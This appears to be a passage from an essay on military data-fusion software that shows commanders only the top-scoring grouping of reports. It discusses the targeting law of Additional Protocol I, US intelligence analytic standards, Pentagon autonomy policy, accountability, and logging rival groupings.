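| Search for a fourth carrier | Not found | 0.29 |

Looking at C is better because either result nearly settles the question. The search is convincing only if it finds something. It has a 68 percent chance of finding nothing, which would still leave grouping I with a probability of 0.29, high enough to matter. In the example of the two approaches, waiting for further evidence would still be worthwhile if the delay caused no more harm than before.

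The Navy's designers had a similar purpose for their list of assumptions. An officer who treats an aircraft as a threat may have to assume that it carries a weapon, and seeing that assumption on the screen might prompt the officer to send a friendly aircraft to check. Some of the officers in Rummel's interviews would likewise rather get someone to look at a doubtful aircraft than study the computer's reasoning about it. But Morrison and colleagues do not report how often teams sent an aircraft to look, so it is unclear from their results whether the list had this effect.

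A suggestion for the next observation needs only one line, including the reason for it. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison distinguish displays that tell people what to do from those that tell them what is going on, and cite research in which the second kind gave people a more accurate understanding of the situation. An officer can only accept or refuse the instruction "Send the drone to C", whereas "Identifying C would show whether a carrier is missing" also helps someone who has no drone but has a patrol nearby.

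### A display for a few seconds

For a commander in a hurry, the screen could mark C and show an "either, or" statement, the consequence of each grouping and the next observation. Staff with more time could open the table of evidence. The text would give percentages only if the system had calibrated probabilities, and it would not repeat what the map already shows about A, B, D, E and F.

Designers would still have to test this with officers. They could show some officers only grouping II and others the full text, then compare their decisions and how long they took. Unlike the experiment with the emails, the test should include near-ties in which the leading grouping is right, so that it also measures how often seeing a rival leads officers to the wrong choice.

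At a normal reading speed of four words a second, this version takes about eight seconds:

> **C could belong to either of two platoons, and it is too close to call.** If C is with D, E and F, they form a full carrier platoon. If it is with A and B, a fourth carrier is unseen and both approaches are at risk. A drone can identify C in 10 minutes.

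## What law, intelligence standards and military policy require

The main rules on targeting, intelligence analysis and autonomous weapons do not mention rival groupings of reports, but they contain general duties about how to handle doubt. How those duties apply determines what an armed force owes a commander when software finds a rival grouping.

### The duty to verify a target

The central text on targeting is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and covers wars between states. Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

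Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 has a narrower rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. If in doubt, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action.

Choosing a wrong grouping often has no consequences under these articles. Groupings I and II from the six-vehicle example both contain only military vehicles, so a commander who picks the wrong one may lose a battle without breaking the law. The rules on doubt matter when one grouping makes a vehicle look military and another doesn't.

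### A truck behind a column

Suppose four army trucks are driving along a road, followed by an unidentified truck, X, and then two farm trucks. The system has to sort all seven into two groups. X has a conflict of 0.05 with each army truck and 0.10 with each farm truck. Army trucks conflict strongly with farm trucks, and all other conflicts are zero. Grouping X with the army trucks gives a score of 1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.185, and grouping it with the farm trucks gives 1 − 0.90² = 0.190. The system chooses the lower score, so it shows a column of five army trucks.

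A fifth army truck that also had a conflict of 0.05 with X would raise the first score to 0.226, and the screen would show X as farm traffic even though nothing about X had changed. The score counts a conflict for every truck in the group, so a longer column can exclude X.

Now a commander considers an air strike on the column. Under Article 52, a truck is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A hired farm truck full of shells would qualify, but a farmer's truck stuck behind the army would not, however close the vehicles were. X's legal status therefore doesn't depend on its group. The grouping is only evidence of what X is doing, and here it is weak evidence.

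An officer who knew about both groupings would have reason to doubt the driver's status and would have to treat the driver as a civilian unless something else removed that doubt. Article 57 would also require a closer look if one was feasible, as it clearly would be if a drone could identify X in two minutes and the column was an hour from the front. If the column was about to reach friendly troops, waiting might not be feasible, but the commander might still be able to aim at the front trucks or strike after X had turned off. Attacking the four army trucks could be lawful even with X nearby, but the commander would have to count the driver's possible death as civilian harm and weigh it against the military advantage.

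An officer who sees five army symbols has no reason to do any of this. Calibrated probabilities would not help if the system used them only to choose the most probable grouping. If X had a 51 percent probability of belonging to the column, the map would mark it as military, and if an armed force attacked every such truck, 49 of every hundred it hit would be farm trucks.

### What is settled and what is argued

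The duty to verify targets binds the states that have ratified the protocol. There were 175 by June 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed the protocol but never ratified it. The Red Cross considers the duty part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified a treaty. Governments also broadly agree that a commander's decision should be judged by the information available at the time, not by what came out later.

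Governments disagree about how much doubt it takes to protect someone. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption about persons applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information. It added that the presumption doesn't override a commander's duty to protect the troops. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* at first denied that customary law contained any such presumption, but a 2023 revision told commanders to presume protection unless the available information indicates a military objective. Neither government gave a percentage. A 49 percent chance that X is a farm truck would be substantial doubt on almost any reading, and a 2 percent chance probably wouldn't.

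Lawyers could also disagree about whether the presumption about objects covers X. The examples in Article 52 are all buildings. One lawyer could argue that the presumption applies because trucks normally serve civilian purposes, and another that it does not apply to an unidentified truck right behind an army column. Article 50 would still protect the driver.

Article 57 requires all its precautions only as far as they are feasible, as Queguiner notes in a Red Cross journal. The British declaration defines "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. If the program already has the second grouping in memory, showing it takes a few seconds of someone's attention, so it is hard to call infeasible except when those seconds matter.

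It is harder to say whether a grouping that the software found but didn't show counts as available information. Commanders can't weigh a grouping they never saw, which suggests that it shouldn't count. But Article 57 also binds the people who plan an attack, and if hidden groupings didn't count, an armed force could reduce its legal duties by buying software that conceals doubt. The first argument seems stronger for an individual commander, especially in a criminal trial, where prosecutors usually have to prove knowledge or intent. The second seems stronger for the armed force as a whole.

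### What analysts have to disclose

Analysts in the US intelligence agencies have to disclose much more. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and a faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, Congress required reviews of whether intelligence reports "properly caveat and express uncertainties", as the National Intelligence University recounts. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by ODNI, the office that oversees the agencies, and better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, sets out the detailed rules.

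Under the directive, reports should explain how likely a major judgment is, what causes the uncertainty and what new information would change the judgment. Analysts have to describe likelihood with terms from a fixed scale. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent, "roughly even chance" means 45 to 55 percent, and "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. If grouping I has a probability of 0.49 and grouping II has 0.51, an analyst would have to call each a roughly even chance, whereas a map that shows only grouping II presents that grouping as fact.

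Analysts who state a confidence level, meaning how solid the basis for a judgment is, must put it in a separate sentence from the likelihood. An analyst could write: "There is a roughly even chance that C belongs with the carriers. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on distances alone." The likelihood scale applies only to probabilities, so it can't be used for a bare metaconflict score.

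Under the directive, reports should also identify and assess plausible rival hypotheses, particularly when uncertainty is large or an improbable event would have serious effects. For each one, they should discuss matters such as its assumptions, likelihood or implications, and list signs that would make it more or less likely. For grouping I, one such sign is a fourth carrier.

Two less prominent provisions are also relevant to maps. Analytic content in visual form should meet the same standards as text, so a conclusion drawn as a symbol still needs its doubts stated. Recurrent reports should note any change in judgment, and reports in general should make clear whether new information or different reasoning caused it. A map that switches from grouping II to grouping I without comment meets neither requirement.

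But the directive also says that reports should put a clear main message first, and that analysts shouldn't avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong. That counts against endless lists and against a label so vague that it fits every grouping. Analysts may also adapt the standards to the time they have. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* objects that relevance to decision-makers comes only fifth among the nine detailed standards, and says analysis that arrives too late is useless. A one-line warning about C would satisfy both concerns.

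Most of these provisions use "should" rather than "must", and they cover the analytic products of intelligence agencies, which probably don't include a brigade's live map. Later amendments dealt with the official who hears analysts' complaints and with annual training, not with uncertainty or alternatives.

### Does anything similar bind the software?

McMahon (2024), a US intelligence analyst, notes in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* that Directive 203 does not explicitly address technology. To meet the directive's standard on alternatives, McMahon concludes, a generative AI tool would have to offer a plausible alternative, state the assumptions behind it and explain why it was less persuasive than the main judgment. When two groupings fit almost equally well, an honest explanation might be that the alternative was hardly less persuasive.

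McMahon proposed adding a rule that analysts who use generative AI must rely on their own judgment and be able to explain their reasoning. The proposal deliberately excludes the large volumes of data that software may have processed beforehand, and reports are usually grouped during that processing. An analyst could therefore follow the rule and still reason from a platoon that the software had inferred by choosing one grouping of reports over another by a margin of 0.003. McMahon also acknowledges that analysts may not know when or how an AI tool contributed to the findings they use.

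ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also called Directive 505, defines AI broadly enough that it would probably cover a grouping program. It requires intelligence agencies to design and deploy AI, "when relevant", so that their staff can meet analytic standards, including those of Directive 203. Staff must be able to review, challenge and reject the AI's recommendations, and the agencies must be able to audit the AI.

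This gives a reasonable legal argument for keeping rival groupings, because an analyst who should assess plausible alternatives can't assess one that the program has deleted. But the directive doesn't require the program to search for alternatives, and "when relevant" leaves room for dispute. The directive also applies to intelligence agencies, not to every headquarters that uses a fusion system. It exempts AI supplied by an agency's parent department if the AI has no intelligence use and doesn't run on intelligence networks.

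Directive 505 takes its risk rules from an October 2024 presidential memorandum. In June 2026 the White House issued another memorandum, which pushed national-security agencies to adopt AI faster (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*). Directive 505's clause about analytic standards refers to Directive 203, not to the 2024 memorandum, so changing the risk rules would not by itself remove the clause.

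### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, number 3000.09, leaves out decision support systems. Their memo, *AI Decision Support Systems*, describes these as software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets and ranks courses of action. They say such systems have attracted little scrutiny because officials presume that a human still makes the decision. They think this presumption is wrong because the software shapes the options before the human sees them.

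The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) says its purpose concerns autonomous and semi-autonomous functions "in weapon systems", which suggests that it does not cover stand-alone software for grouping intelligence reports. However, its definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes functions such as identifying potential targets and pointing them out to operators. A grouping program built into an air-defence battery might therefore fall under the directive, while the same program used for a map display at headquarters would not.

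A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. CSIS wants the update to treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which could extend the directive to software that helps choose targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions instead. It described the update as still pending on July 24, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

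Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to cover decision support and to require four things:

- a named person in the chain of command who is accountable for each engagement that involves such a system
- careful human review of every target the AI generates, at each stage
- readable records of the system's reasoning
- a legal review of the system as a means or method of warfare.

The second requirement would do little to reveal a hidden grouping, because reviewers could examine truck X at every stage and still see the same column of five each time. The third requirement would help only if the records included the options the program rejected. A program like the 2001 one does not reason in sentences, so the nearest equivalent to written reasoning is a list of the groupings it compared, with their scores.

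### Who is responsible?

What happens to X depends on the engineer who sets the distance limits and the margin, the staff who decide whether the screen shows rival groupings, and the commander who orders the strike. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, likewise places designers, operators and commanders in a single chain of accountability.

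Article 57 applies to the commander and the staff who plan the attack. It is a poor fit for an engineer who chose the 300-metre limit years earlier and knows nothing about this road. But the engineer knows, or can find out, how often a difference of a few metres changes the result. The engineer could fairly be held responsible for testing that, recording why the limit is 300 metres, and telling the buyer about near-ties. Ganesh and colleagues do not count a choice as intentional if the developer made it only because nothing else was available. An engineer who copies a limit from an older program has no better reason for choosing it, even if its effects are well known.

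The staff often have the most control over whether the commander sees a rival grouping, because they know which decisions depend on the map and can change the display. If the engineer told them about near-ties and they switched off the warnings to keep the screen tidy, they bear much of the responsibility. If the manufacturer provided no way to show these warnings, that responsibility falls on the manufacturer and the officials who bought the system.

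Directive 505 makes intelligence staff responsible for decisions they base on AI. That is fair if they can challenge the AI, as the directive also requires. It is much less fair to hold a commander responsible for a choice that the software hid. But a commander who knows that the system hides near-ties and doesn't ask about them before a strike can't use ignorance as an excuse.

### The complaint against arbitrary choices

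Even a lawful choice can seem wrong if nobody had a reason for it. In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) discuss a person who is refused a loan under one model but would have been approved under another, equally accurate one. They ask what justifies using the first model, since it is no more accurate than the second.

They distinguish arbitrary choices from random ones. A choice is arbitrary if people make it without thinking, perhaps without knowing there was a choice. It is random if they deliberately leave it to chance, which requires a reason. A public housing lottery is random in this sense, and can be fair when many applicants have equally strong claims. If a random seed decides which platoon appears on a map and nobody considered its effect, the choice is arbitrary in their sense, even though a random number produced it.

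Black and colleagues also describe views that weaken the complaint. The legal scholar Kim argues that nobody is entitled to a particular model when another is equally accurate. Creel and Hellman hold that arbitrariness is a problem only if the same algorithm shuts a person out everywhere, for example because all lenders use it. Other legal scholars want protection against arbitrary decisions even when a person could succeed elsewhere.

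Kim's argument works less well for the driver of truck X, who has no right to a particular grouping but does have a right not to be attacked as a soldier on the basis of a guess. Creel and Hellman's condition fits military systems closely. A borrower rejected by one bank can try another, but if the program behind a shared map wrongly puts X in the column, the artillery, the drone operators and the pilots may all see X as an army truck.

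The commander's complaint is instead about authority. Choosing which risk to take is the commander's job, and the software has made part of that choice without reporting it.

Some choices have to be made without a decisive reason. If two roads are equally threatened and there is one reserve force, the commander has to send it down one of them or hold it back, and may have no reason to prefer either road. Refusing to act would also be a choice, and possibly a worse one. Tossing a coin can be sensible because it makes the decision harder for the enemy to predict.

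This answers the complaint that the commander chose arbitrarily, because the commander knew about the tie and had a reason to settle it quickly. It doesn't justify hiding the tie. It also doesn't justify tossing a coin over X, because the law already has a rule for doubt about whether someone is a civilian.

### What a log would reveal

Suppose an air strike has killed the driver of X, who turns out to have been a farmer. If the program kept no log of alternatives, investigators will find that the map showed five army symbols and the commander believed it. They may well conclude the error was unfortunate but reasonable. From a log, they could learn that 50 seconds before the strike the program had scored another grouping only 0.005 below the one on the map, and that a display setting kept it off the screen.

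To establish this, the log needs more than the system's outputs. INSS proposes a continuous archive of system function, decision sequences and operator inputs, which investigators could use to check legal compliance. An archive limited to what appeared on the screen would miss the rival. The log should also record:

- the reports the program had received and the time each arrived
- the software version, the settings and the random seed
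- every grouping within the margin, with its score
- what each screen showed, and whether anyone opened a rival.

Investigators could then rerun the program with the original settings and again with one setting changed at a time. If moving a distance limit by three metres takes X out of the column, they can ask the engineer why the limit was set there. They could also check whether such near-ties came up every day, which would mean the staff had plenty of warning.

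Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle. A grouping of 17 vehicles takes 21 bytes, with one byte for each vehicle's group and four for the score. Saving 1,000 groupings every ten seconds would take about 181 megabytes a day.

A log can also protect people. If it shows that the rival grouping scored far behind, or appeared only after the strike, the commander had good reason to trust the map. But investigators would have to guard against hindsight. When hundreds of groupings score almost alike, one of them may well turn out to be right, and its presence in the log doesn't prove that anyone should have acted on it. The log also can't prove what the commander would have done after seeing the rival grouping.

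Logging also gives a manufacturer that worries about lawsuits a reason to design a program that never looks for rival groupings, because its log would then contain nothing embarrassing. The log should therefore record how the program searched and for how long, so that investigators can tell whether it looked for rivals and found none or never looked.
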